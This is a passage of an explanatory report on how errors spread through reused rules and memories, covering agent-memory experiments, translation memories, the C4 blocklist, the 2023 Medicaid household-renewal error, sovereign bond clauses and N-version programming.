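| Store | A sentence and its translation | A task and the attempt, or a lesson drawn from it |
| Retrieve | Similar sentences | Similar tasks |
| Use | A person accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion | A model reads the records and acts |
| Save | The version the person approved | The result, with or without a check |

Translation memory and agent memory both rank entries by how similar the questions are, which doesn't show whether the stored answer was right. The main difference is that a translator can check the suggestion against the source before saving anything, while an agent's result can go straight into memory.

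Mistakes and corrections may also spread to more tasks through an agent's memory than through translation tools. Those tools generally apply a new correction only to exact or near-exact repetitions, according to *APEX-VW* (2026), so translators often have to fix the same machine-translation error repeatedly. An agent can apply a stored lesson to any task that looks related.

### What happens when an agent stores everything?

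Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, all built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

The researchers compared four policies for adding to the memory. The agent could add nothing, store every attempt, store the attempts that a language model judged acceptable, or store only those that matched the known correct answer. The last policy stood in for a careful human reviewer. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

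| What the agent added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts a model accepted | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that were correct | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt made two of the three agents perform worse than storing nothing new. Storing only correct attempts helped all three, but an agent in real use has no answer key to check its attempts against.

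A memory can still be useful when it contains many mistakes. With the model's check, the health-records agent stored 1,781 new attempts but answered only about 750 questions correctly. At least 58% of the new entries were wrong, yet the agent did almost twice as well as with its original examples alone. One likely reason is that a query that gives a wrong answer can still contain code worth reusing.

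Xiong and colleagues also found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this pattern experience-following, and they found it with two larger models too, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Similar driving situations call for similar paths anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that the agents were copying.

Their test of error-free memories is more convincing. They gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better, and since nothing else had changed, the stored mistakes must have been lowering its success. The gap kept growing when the agent stored every attempt or relied on the model's check. When it stored only successful attempts, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the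 correct paths.

### Deleting records that lead to failure

A correct record can also be unhelpful when the stored task resembles the new one but needs a different solution. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. Most of the eleven Japanese translations of "Selecting" would cause the same problem on a new page.

As a remedy, Xiong and colleagues tracked how the task went each time the agent used a record. If the agent had retrieved a record several times and the tasks had gone badly on average, the software deleted it. When outcomes were judged against correct answers, this raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks, with a gain of about one point in driving. When a language model judged the outcomes instead, success on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. They explain that an unreliable judge can lead the software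 to delete useful records.

This method is better at catching rules that usually fail than rules that fail only in unusual cases. The health-records agent deleted an entry if 70% or fewer of the tasks that used it succeeded. Suppose a taxi in Nevada used the copied California signal rule for ten turns, eight of them legal turns in built-up districts and two of them illegal turns elsewhere. The rule would score 80% and stay in the library. Someone would also have to judge each turn against Nevada law, and anyone able to do that could have corrected the rule directly.

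### Can a deleted mistake come back?

Many agents store short lessons drawn from their attempts, with or without the attempts themselves. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a wrong lesson can do damage. In error propagation, the agent retrieves the lesson and acts on it. In error reproduction, the record of that action later becomes material for a new lesson with the same error.

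Suppose a driving agent stores the lesson "signal for 100 feet before any turn", follows it on a country road in Nevada, and records an uneventful trip. A maintainer then deletes the lesson. The trip record remains, so the next time the agent summarises its trips, it may conclude again that 100 feet is enough.

Wang and colleagues break the chance of this happening in one round of lesson-writing into three parts:

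q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the agent draws on records made while a faulty lesson was in use, α is the chance that the new lesson is then faulty, and η is the chance that the agent stores it. If these were 50%, 40% and 90%, their product would be 18%. A maintainer could lower this figure by excluding the affected records, improving how the agent writes lessons, or rejecting faulty ones before storage. The formula doesn't show that errors multiply over time. It also doesn't show that the old lesson caused the new mistake, because agents sometimes write faulty lessons from sound records too.

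Their solution, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records of past attempts but stores no lessons. The agent can write fresh guidance for each task but discards it afterward. They tested this with three open-weight models on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science. Each agent had ten rounds of 50 training tasks, followed by tasks it had not trained on.

Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9% success, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only records, 49.0% for those that stored only lessons and 49.3% for those that stored both. All of these averages were higher than the 40.6% for an agent without memory. Stored lessons were better than no memory in all nine combinations of model and task type.

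A more direct comparison had the same system keep its guidance for later tasks. The success rate fell in all four settings tested. On household chores, Llama-4-Scout dropped from 54.7% to 26.7%, while the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next dropped only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

These results show that storing lessons can hurt performance, but not that errors pass from one lesson to the next. To test for that, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 points. But a sound lesson that agents used mainly for hard tasks would also be flagged, and its descendants might be too. Wang and colleagues treat the association as descriptive.

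They also measured the immediate effect of wrong instructions by having Qwen3-Coder-Next attempt 30 everyday computer tasks. It completed 23% without a skill, 40% with a correct skill and 20% with a wrong one. With so few tasks, the difference between a wrong skill and none is about one task. The main harm from the wrong skills was losing the help that correct ones would have given.

Reviewing lessons before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5, a stronger model, screened new lessons for the shopping tasks, the success rate of an agent that relied on stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to the Anti-Persistence agent lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Lessons that pass review can evidently still hurt an agent that would otherwise have written guidance for the task at hand.

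### Successful attempts in an outdated language

Researchers disagree about whether raw records are safer to keep. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that agents tend to follow past successes closely, which can cause errors when the context changes slightly. It therefore favours extracting general lessons from the records.

In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents completed fewer household tasks when given full records of earlier successful attempts. They tested the agents on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, with records retrieved from a pool of 252 successful attempts. The 14-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen2.5 completed 72.4% of the tasks without records and 20.1% with full records. The 72-billion-parameter version fell from 87.3% to 69.4%.

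The stored attempts used an older version of the simulator's command language, so they were outdated, like a rule based on a repealed statute. Filtering out failed attempts would not have helped because every attempt had succeeded.

Li and colleagues tested whether the length of the records caused the failures. Cutting them from about 15,400 tokens (pieces of words) to 2,000 raised the smaller model's success rate to only 23.1%. Rewriting the outdated commands, which changed 19 of 877 lines (about 2%), raised it to 82.1%, well above its score without memory. The outdated commands had therefore caused most of the failures. Records made in the current command language also helped, with 79.9% success.

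The repair was easy because Li and colleagues had an exact table of old commands and their replacements. A similar table could update a formalised rule after a programmer renamed a variable, but it couldn't update Nevada's bicycle-passing rule after the legislature extended it to electric scooters, because that amendment changed who the rule protects.

The outdated records affected larger models less, but still lowered their performance. Even gpt-5.4-mini, a much newer model than Qwen2.5, fell from 78.4% without the records to 59.7% with them.

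### How often is the memory to blame?

An agent that fails a task when using a memory might have failed without it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured this by running an agent again without any memory. It failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before, compared with only 6.5% when it had stored lessons. Counting every new failure as damage from the memory would therefore exaggerate the problem.

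To find failures that memory caused, Lee and colleagues took 355 cases from five memory systems in which an agent failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared the failed and successful attempts to find where they diverged. It traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases, and in 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task, which is a form of context loss. The agent misused a valid item in 45 cases and overlooked a better one in 28. The model found no link to memory in the remaining 171 failures.

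One wrong lesson was that a household task was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp. The record of the original attempt contradicted this, but the agent had only the lesson.

Lee and colleagues therefore linked each lesson to a summary and the full record of the attempt it came from. Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 points without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links added. Failures caused by wrong or inapplicable lessons fell from 26 to 13.

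The links help only if the agent follows them. The agent was instructed to check the original attempt when a lesson lacked detail, came from a failed attempt or conflicted with another lesson, or when an action failed. A clear but wrong lesson from a successful attempt might meet none of these conditions until the agent had already acted on it. In the text-based simulations, the agent opened the source material in 44% of attempts at hard tasks but only 22% of attempts at easy ones.

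### Language models with the wrong translation in front of them

No published experiment appears to have given a language model a translation memory with planted errors, as Bowker and Ford did with people. The closest is *Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), which gave models wrong explanations of idioms. For the Finnish phrase "kankkulan kaivoon", which means "down the drain", the models received either the correct meaning, one of several distorted versions, or the opposite, "to good use". The experiment covered ten language pairs, with 200 sentences each.

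Another language model scored each translation from 0 to 3 for how faithfully it conveyed the idiom. The table gives the average scores for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without step-by-step reasoning.

| Meaning supplied | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Opposite | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

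Correct meanings helped the models a great deal, but with opposite meanings they did worse than with no help. Reasoning increased the damage. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the supplied meaning didn't fit and then used it anyway. Similarly, some of Ford's professionals said they had noticed the false matches but left them alone.

The models' confidence was no use as a warning either. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in its translation of the idiom rose when the supplied meaning was the opposite of the right one, even though its accuracy fell. A library that triggered human review only when the model's confidence was low could miss these cases.

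Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples that paired wrong meanings with correct translations. For French idioms, its score rose from 0.7 to 1.8 when it was given opposite meanings, but fell from 2.5 to 2.2 when it was given correct ones. The model had learned to rely less on all the meanings it was given, including correct ones.

Idioms are a hard test because a model has little besides the supplied meaning to rely on when a phrase is unfamiliar. The models relied more on the supplied meaning in languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Persian. A model might be less likely to accept an error in a familiar traffic rule than in an obscure local by-law.

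Stronger models also gain less from stored translations. In *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026), five similar example translations raised a small Llama model's German score from 15.5 to 27.0 on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The larger Qwen2.5-14B improved only from 55.3 to 56.2. Random examples helped the small model almost as much as similar ones, so it probably learned more about how to do the task than about what the sentences meant.

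A strong model doesn't always ignore material it doesn't need. In *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (2024), example sentences and passages from a grammar improved GPT-3.5's translations, but the same kinds of material lowered GPT-4o's quality score from 0.66 to between 0.56 and 0.59.

### Stored safety checks

AGrail (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these systems to a specification library, because it stores checks on what an agent may do. It inspects an agent's actions before they take effect. For example, before an agent moves a file, AGrail can check whether the move would overwrite another file with the same name.

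AGrail stores each set of checks with a description of the action they apply to. When an agent proposes a similar action, one language model retrieves the checks and revises, merges or adds to them. Another model runs the checks, sometimes with the help of a program, and deletes any that seem redundant or wrong. AGrail then blocks or allows the action and saves the revised checks.

Luo and colleagues tested whether checks that AGrail learned on some websites were useful on other kinds of site. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AGrail scored 89.7 out of 100 without memory, 93.9 with a fixed memory filled earlier, and 94.6 when it could keep updating the memory. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 65.9, 68.0 and 77.8. Most of GPT-4o-mini's improvement therefore came from revising the checks rather than reusing them unchanged.

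They also reused a memory of checks for web agents in an agent that handles intensive-care records, where rules limit which staff may see which data. Performance didn't fall with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by 5.6% with GPT-4o. This suggests that checks from one field may not do much harm in another, at least when a model can revise them.

None of these transfer tests measured how wrong checks spread. Luo and colleagues came closest when they started AGrail's memory with irrelevant and redundant checks and tested whether it would clean them up while handling the same action repeatedly. The stored checks moved close to the intended ones and stabilised after about four rounds. But an irrelevant check is easier to recognise than one that is relevant and subtly wrong. The researchers also measured closeness by text similarity, so a check that had lost the word "not" could still score highly.

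AGrail may also be better at removing checks that are too strict than checks that are too lax. The model that carries out the checks can delete one that blocks a legitimate action, and a user whose task has stopped is likely to complain. If a check wrongly allows an agent to open a patient's file, the task continues, and the check stays in memory for the next similar request.

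## Are there known cases of one rule error repeated across many systems?

A faulty check in one agent's memory affects only that agent. Rule errors have had wider effects in a list of banned words for AI training data, the software that renews US health coverage, and the wording of government bonds. None of these cases involves a library of formalised norms, and the health coverage error probably didn't spread by copying.

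### From search suggestions to training data

Developers usually filter the web pages that language models learn from, often to keep out hateful, obscene or sexual text. To do this, the creators of C4, a large collection of English web pages, deleted any page containing a word on a public list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that the list was first made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

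A crude list does little harm in search suggestions, because people can still type a word that the search engine doesn't suggest. In C4, a single listed word removed the whole page. This is a case of context loss, because a list that was reasonable for search suggestions was wrong for filtering pages.

The list cut C4 from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (here, words and punctuation marks) to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, removing 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 427 for the pages that stayed. A rule that one word can trigger is bound to delete long pages more often. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, and such words appeared at random, the rule would delete about 4% of 400-word pages and 13% of 1,400-word pages.

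Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. This suggests that the list removed much more than its users intended, though the remaining 69% isn't an error rate, because a page about politics can also be hateful.

The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are uncertain because they come from a statistical model trained on tweets, and they describe the language of a page, not its author. Part of the difference may come from words whose meaning depends on the speaker, such as a form of a racial slur on the list that many Black speakers use without hostility.

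Among the identities that Dodge and colleagues examined, the list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. They read a sample of 50 deleted pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list also misses hateful text that contains none of the listed words.

The effects of the list then reached other systems through C4. Developers used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, then two of the largest English language models. Researchers later trained T5 further to produce UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. Anyone who used UnifiedQA depended on the decision to delete those pages, but the model contained no list for them to inspect.

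Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists for this purpose and published a version of C4 without the blocklist filter. That version helps developers who train new models, but it can't restore the missing pages to models already trained on the filtered one. They also expected models trained on C4 to perform worse on text from and about the affected groups. They measured what the blocklist removed but didn't test this prediction by comparing models trained with and without the filter.

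### Medicaid renewals by household

Medicaid is the US programme that pays for health care for people with low incomes. States run it under federal rules and normally check once a year whether each person still qualifies. They must first try to do this with information they already have, such as wage records, in an automatic step called ex parte renewal. They may ask people for more only if that information isn't enough.

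The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, wrote to every state on 30 August 2023 about an error in this step. As CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) explains, federal regulations require a separate decision for each person. Let E(i) stand for "the state's information confirms that person i is eligible". The rule for automatic renewal is then

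E(i) → renew person i

Some states' systems checked the household as a whole. For a household of n people, they in effect applied

(E(1) AND E(2) AND … AND E(n)) → renew everyone

and sent the household a form if any one of the conditions failed. If the form didn't come back, everyone lost coverage.

Children were especially at risk because they can qualify at higher family incomes than adults. In most states the limit for adults is at or below 133% of the federal poverty level, while the median limit for children is 255%. Suppose a mother and her two children have an income of 180% of the poverty level in a state with those limits. The state can confirm from wage records that both children are eligible, but not that their mother is. It should renew the children at once and ask only the mother for more information. Under the household rule, all three could lose coverage if one form is not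 returned.

The two rules give the same answer for people who live alone, so a test that used only single applicants would not reveal the error. The difference grows with household size. If the state's information confirmed each person's eligibility 70% of the time, independently of the others, a correct system would automatically renew 70% of people in four-person households. The household rule would renew 24%, which is 0.7 to the fourth power. Real family members share much of the same information, so the actual gap would be smaller.

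The error was also hard to see in the records, because a child who lost coverage this way looked like any other child whose family hadn't returned its paperwork. During the pandemic, states that accepted extra federal funding had to keep people enrolled, so for three years the error could cause few people to lose coverage. States could begin ending coverage again in April 2023.

Staff of the US Digital Service (USDS), a federal technology team, found the error in several states' systems while giving technical help, according to USDS's *Individual/household determinations*. Earlier reviews had missed it. In March 2023, CMS had assessed states' renewal processes and found that 35 states broke at least one requirement. But Mueller's *State, feds differ on explaining why 100,000 Nevadans lost Medicaid coverage* quotes the head of the national association of Medicaid directors, who wrote that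 nobody raised the household question when states and CMS planned their corrections. Some states had worked with CMS to certify their systems without hearing of a problem.

CMS gave the states two weeks to report whether they had the error. Those that did had to stop removing the people it affected, restore coverage to anyone who had wrongly lost it, and fix their systems. A state that couldn't quickly work out which members of a household were eligible had to restore coverage to all of them.

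On 21 September, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) reported that the error had affected 30 states and nearly 500,000 people. The list in Healthcare Dive shows that the 30 include Washington, D.C. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later used CMS data to count 29 states and about 420,000 people in *Federal Oversight of State Eligibility Redeterminations Should Reflect Lessons Learned after COVID-19* (2024). One of the 29 corrected the error before anyone lost coverage.

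CMS officials told GAO that all of these people had their coverage back by January 2024. By April 2024, some states had permanently fixed their software, while others still had staff checking individuals by hand until they could automate the process.

### Copying or a common cause?

Copying is an obvious explanation when 30 systems contain the same error, but separate teams can also make the same mistake if a norm is easy to misread. If half of all teams would misread the renewal rule in the same way, about 25 of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., would get it wrong without copying anything. In Vernie and Grabmair's study, two of the models that formalised EU consumer law made the same mistake, although each wrote its own version.

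Shared details that neither the norm nor a natural misreading would explain are better evidence of copying. Suppose two programs contain the same misspelt variable name, and only one programmer in 1,000 would misspell it that way. The chance that the second program would match the first by coincidence is one in 1,000, so copying is much more likely. The blocklist requires no such inference, because C4's creators named the list they used.

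The Medicaid error probably didn't come from a single piece of copied code, because USDS describes several forms of it. In some systems, a flag on one person stops the renewal of the whole household. Others apply the lowest income limit in the household to everyone, so children have to meet the adult limit. Others exclude households whose members qualify under different sets of rules, or filter out whole households before the eligibility rules run. These are different programming decisions with similar results. USDS doesn't say how many states had each form, though, so some groups of states may still have shared code.

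A shared vendor is another possible explanation. KFF Health News reports that the consultancy Deloitte has contracts for eligibility systems in 25 states, and it found widespread problems with those systems. It names nine of the states. Four of them (Colorado, Georgia, Kentucky and Pennsylvania) are on the list of places with the household error, and five (Arkansas, Florida, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Texas) are not. If the vendor made no difference, about five of the nine would be on the list, because 30 of the 51 jurisdictions are.

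Nine states are a small and selective sample, but the totals also limit how many of the errors Deloitte could account for. At least five of its 25 client states were not on the list of affected jurisdictions, so at most 20 of the 30 on the list could have been its clients. At least ten must have got the error some other way. This assumes that Deloitte had the same clients in 2023 as when KFF Health News counted them.

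The accusation that Deloitte repeated errors across states concerns other faults. In the National Health Law Program's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to act over the Texas system. KFF Health News quotes the complaint's claim that the same errors recurred in Texas and other states. A Deloitte executive called the claim "without merit". Texas wrongly removed about 100,000 eligible people, but GAO attributes this to other errors, such as ending coverage without processing returned forms. The executive also said that states own the systems and decide which policies to apply. If so, a vendor could build the same error into several systems by following several clients' instructions.

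The best-supported explanation is that states misread the federal requirement in the same way. Illinois officials told GAO that they hadn't understood federal guidance to require a separate automatic review for each person, so they had programmed their system to review households. Nevada, which had to restore coverage for about 114,000 people, described the requirement as "updated guidance", while federal officials called the problem a "glitch". Both sides had reasons to prefer their own account, because a state that had broken a long-standing rule could lose extra federal money, and CMS had helped to certify some of the systems.

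The rule is also easy to misread. States may process a whole household's renewals at the same time but must decide each person's eligibility separately, and a programmer could implement the first part and miss the second. Committees that advise state Medicaid programmes had asked for fewer separate applications from families, which made household processing look like an improvement.

The cause of a repeated error affects how to correct it. Because the states had misread the rule, each had to examine its own system, and the next programmer to read the rule might make the same mistake. In its letter, CMS restated the rule and attached worked scenarios to address this. If the states had instead copied one faulty program, maintainers could have searched for the copies and replaced them.

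### A bond clause with two readings

The role of copying is clearer in government bonds, where lawyers reuse standard wording from one contract to the next. Many of these bonds contain a *pari passu* clause, from the Latin for "on an equal footing". The clause can be read as only giving the bonds equal rank with the government's other debts, or as also requiring the government to pay its creditors proportionately, so that it can't pay some in full while others get nothing.

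The difference became important after Argentina restructured its debt and some creditors refused the new terms. Keenan reports in *Second Circuit Adheres Strictly to the Rules of Contract* that in October 2012 a US appeals court held that Argentina had violated an equal treatment provision in its clause. The courts adopted the proportional reading, so Argentina could not pay only the creditors who had accepted the new terms.

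Credit Slips' *Argentina's (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012) sorted bonds by the wording of this clause and found that nearly half of those issued in the 2000s used language that worked the same way as Argentina's, a share that had grown over time. Creditors could therefore try to use other governments' bonds in the same way, although a court might rule differently if the contract or the debtor's conduct were different.

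The clause had spread without agreement about its purpose. In *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati write that standard contracts for government loans include terms that nobody understands, and that lawyers often explain such terms with stories about their origin. A developer who found the maximum signalling distance that Motional's team added to Nevada's rule might invent a similar story to explain it.

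This case is less clearly an error than the Medicaid one, because the renewal systems contradicted a federal regulation, while a bond contract has no separate official text to contradict. Someone who thinks the courts read the clause correctly would say that the bonds worked as written. *The Pari Passu Clause in Sovereign Bond Contracts* describes much of the debate as a choice between seeing the clause as useless but harmless and seeing it as something to remove because it invites unnecessary lawsuits.

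It is also hard to predict who will benefit from an obscure contract term. Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024) argue in *Contractual Landmines* that such a term can help either side in a later dispute, but that in bond markets the risk that it will help the debtor is especially high. In Argentina's case, the term helped the creditors who had sued.

Lawyers have since tried to correct the wording. *Boilerplate and Contract Interpretation* (2017) discusses efforts to write clauses that explicitly reject the proportional reading. The new wording protects only the bonds that contain it and does not change older ones, which keep the old text, as the copied Rule 152 in Glasgow did.

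### Should legislators use patterns?

People who draft legislation have also debated whether to reuse standard solutions, and Qiu and colleagues summarise the main arguments. The office that drafts UK government bills has published a collection of solutions to recurring policy problems, although Qiu and colleagues note that its scope is still limited.

Lovric warned in 2020 that a mistake in a drafting pattern could spread through an entire legal system. Drafters who relied on patterns might also stop examining the details of each problem and assume that one solution fits them all. Sir Stephen Laws, formerly the UK government's most senior legislative drafter, had described a related "precedent trap" in 2011, in which a drafter looks for a solution that worked for another problem and then adjusts the new problem to fit it. For example, a developer who needs a rule for delivery robots might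 start with a stored rule for bicycles and then treat the robots as bicycles. Checking the stored rule for mistakes wouldn't prevent this, because the rule itself could be correct.

Blackwell had made the opposite case in 1999, borrowing from how programmers organise software. Patterns could make laws simpler and easier to understand, and keep them consistent when legislators amend them. Consistency depends on laws referring to a shared provision, since an amendment wouldn't change pasted copies. At a 2015 conference of legislative drafters, 95% of the audience agreed with Blackwell. The vote shows that the idea appeals to people who would have to use it, but not whether patterns reduce mistakes.

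Lovric's warning is plausible, and the bond clause shows that standard legal wording can carry an unresolved problem into many documents. But avoiding patterns wouldn't necessarily prevent widespread mistakes. The states' renewal systems had different designs and came from several vendors, yet about 30 of them applied the same wrong rule.

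## Is one shared rule safer than many separate ones?

Consistency alone doesn't make a shared rule safe, because the copies can all contain the same error. Blackwell argues that drafting patterns keep laws consistent, and consistency is also a standard argument for translation memories.

### How consistent is reused text?

*Consistency in Translation Memory Corpora* sorts the entries in its four professional translation memories by whether their English texts match and whether their translations match. The table gives a German example of each combination.

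| English | Translation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different | Different | "Callouts window" and "Callouts Window" became "Fenster 'Callouts'" and "Callouts-Fenster" |
| Slightly different | Same | "Plane, perspective" and "Planes, perspective" both became "Ebenen, perspektivische" |
| Same | Different | "Camera button" became both "Kameraknopf" and "Kamera-Schaltfläche" |
| Same | Same | "text background" became "Texthintergrund" both times |

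Across the four memories, repeated English had the same translation about 19 times in 20. Many of the differences were trivial. In the memory with the highest rate of differences, 44% concerned punctuation or spacing. But the study didn't include translators working without a memory, so it can't show how much of the consistency came from the tool.

Once a translation memory contains two translations of the same term, it can spread both. In one Japanese memory, translators rendered "bind", in the sense of linking two parts of a file, sometimes with a verb meaning "restrict" and sometimes with one meaning "relate". Moorkens found that both versions entered the memory on 22 April 2009 and then spread as exact matches. Interviewees said reviewers' final edits rarely got back into the memory, so later review didn't necessarily settle such conflicts.

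Some entries were consistent but wrong. The two entries with the translator's note about "None (Color)" had identical Japanese text, so they counted as a consistent translation. In a German memory, "(CTRL not pressed)" and "(CTRL pressed twice)" were both translated as "Fläche verschoben" ("surface moved"). Moorkens believes someone wrongly accepted a match, and found eight such cases in a sample of about 50,000 entries. A program that looked only for conflicting translations would miss all eight.

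### The same average with a different spread

A simple model shows how sharing changes the risk. Suppose *n* deployments each need a version of the same norm, and each version has a probability *p* of being wrong. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the versions are always right or wrong together. The expected number of faulty deployments is

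np

and the variance, which measures how widely the number varies around that average, is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The correlation doesn't appear in the first formula, so sharing a rule doesn't change the average unless it also changes *p*. But sharing does change the variance. Each deployment contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each pair of deployments adds more if their errors tend to occur together. With 100 deployments there are 4,950 pairs, so even a small correlation can increase the variance a lot.

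The table compares 100 independent rules with one shared rule when *p* is 5%. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| | 100 independent rules | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty deployments | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| Chance that none is faulty | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 10 are faulty | 1.1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are faulty | Practically zero | 5% |

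If each faulty deployment does the same amount of harm however many others are faulty, the average harm is the same in both columns. The larger spread matters when working deployments can take over work from faulty ones. If 5 of a region's 100 ambulance services had to switch off their dispatch software, the region could probably cope because neighbouring services could take some of the calls. That would not work if all 100 switched it off on the same morning.

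Sharing one rule is safer when a single failure anywhere is enough to cause the damage. Suppose 100 clinics can all open the same patient records, and any rule about who may see the records has a 5% chance of a fault that exposes them. The chance that at least one clinic's rule exposes the records is 99.4% if the rules are independent, compared with 5% if all the clinics share one rule.

Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of faulty deployments, so that ten do a hundred times as much harm as one. The average harm is then the variance plus the square of the mean, which is about 30 for independent rules and 500 for the shared rule. The shared rule would need an error probability of about 0.3% instead of 5% to do no more harm on average than the independent rules.

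### What sharing offers in return

A shared rule can have a lower error probability because people can spend more time reviewing it. In the earlier example of easy and hard mistakes, one review left 40% of the mistakes and three left about 17%. If 100 teams each reviewed their own rule once, each rule's error probability would fall from 5% to 2%. Reviewing a single shared rule three times would lower its error probability to about 0.9%, with 97 fewer reviews in total.

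Sharing also makes systems compatible. Suppose half the self-driving cars in a city follow one of the two readings of Nevada's yielding rule and half follow the other. Two cars that meet at random will follow different readings half the time. With one shared rule they never will, and for yielding, that agreement may matter more than which reading the developers chose. Compatibility doesn't help when a norm protects somebody outside the system. If every car uses the AND version of Rule 152, their matching behavior won't make the children beside the school any safer.

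A further advantage is that any user can discover a fault on behalf of all the others. If each of 100 users independently has a 2% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

or 87%. With separate rules, each faulty deployment would have only its own 2% chance of being corrected.

The 87% holds only if every user can encounter the fault. If only ten of the 100 users drive on rural roads in Nevada, the chance that someone discovers the missing 300-foot requirement is 18%. Users also have to report what they find, and only one of the four translators in the study by Ribas López did. If one in four users who found the fault reported it, the chance of at least one report from 100 users would be 39%.

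The correction then has to reach every deployment, but copies of agent skills matched a later version of their source only about a fifth of the time. At that rate, an 87% chance of discovery would lead to a correction in about 17% of deployments on average. That is still better than 2%, but much less protection than the 87% suggests.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The case for separate rules depends on the assumption that different teams make different mistakes. Engineers who build safety-critical software have relied on the same assumption in N-version programming. Several teams write programs to the same requirements, and the system compares their outputs or takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much.

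*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption with 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California. Each student wrote a program to check radar points against 15 mainly geometric conditions and decide whether a small anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

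The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of these, eight programs failed at once. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Having the programs written at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program also failed on all of them.

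About half of the faults involved more than one program. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. The mistake came from an incomplete analysis of the geometry, so having another person do the same analysis didn't reliably prevent it.

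Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from ambiguous requirements, because an earlier experiment had already exposed the problems in the requirements document. Laws are seldom tested this way before people formalise them. Every team that formalises Nevada's rule on yielding starts from the same undefined term, which gives them another reason to make the same mistake.

The experiment shows that separately written programs don't fail independently, but it doesn't show that they are as risky as copies. Fitting the variance formula to Knight and Leveson's counts gives an average *r* of about 0.02. Joint failures were ten times as common as independence would predict, but the predicted number was very low because the programs were so reliable. In the example with 100 deployments, an *r* of 0.02 raises the standard deviation only from 2.2 to 3.8, compared with 21.8 for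 a shared rule. The comparison is rough because Knight and Leveson measured whether programs failed on the same inputs, not whether teams misread the same norm. They also tested only one problem, with programs of no more than about 1,000 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience.

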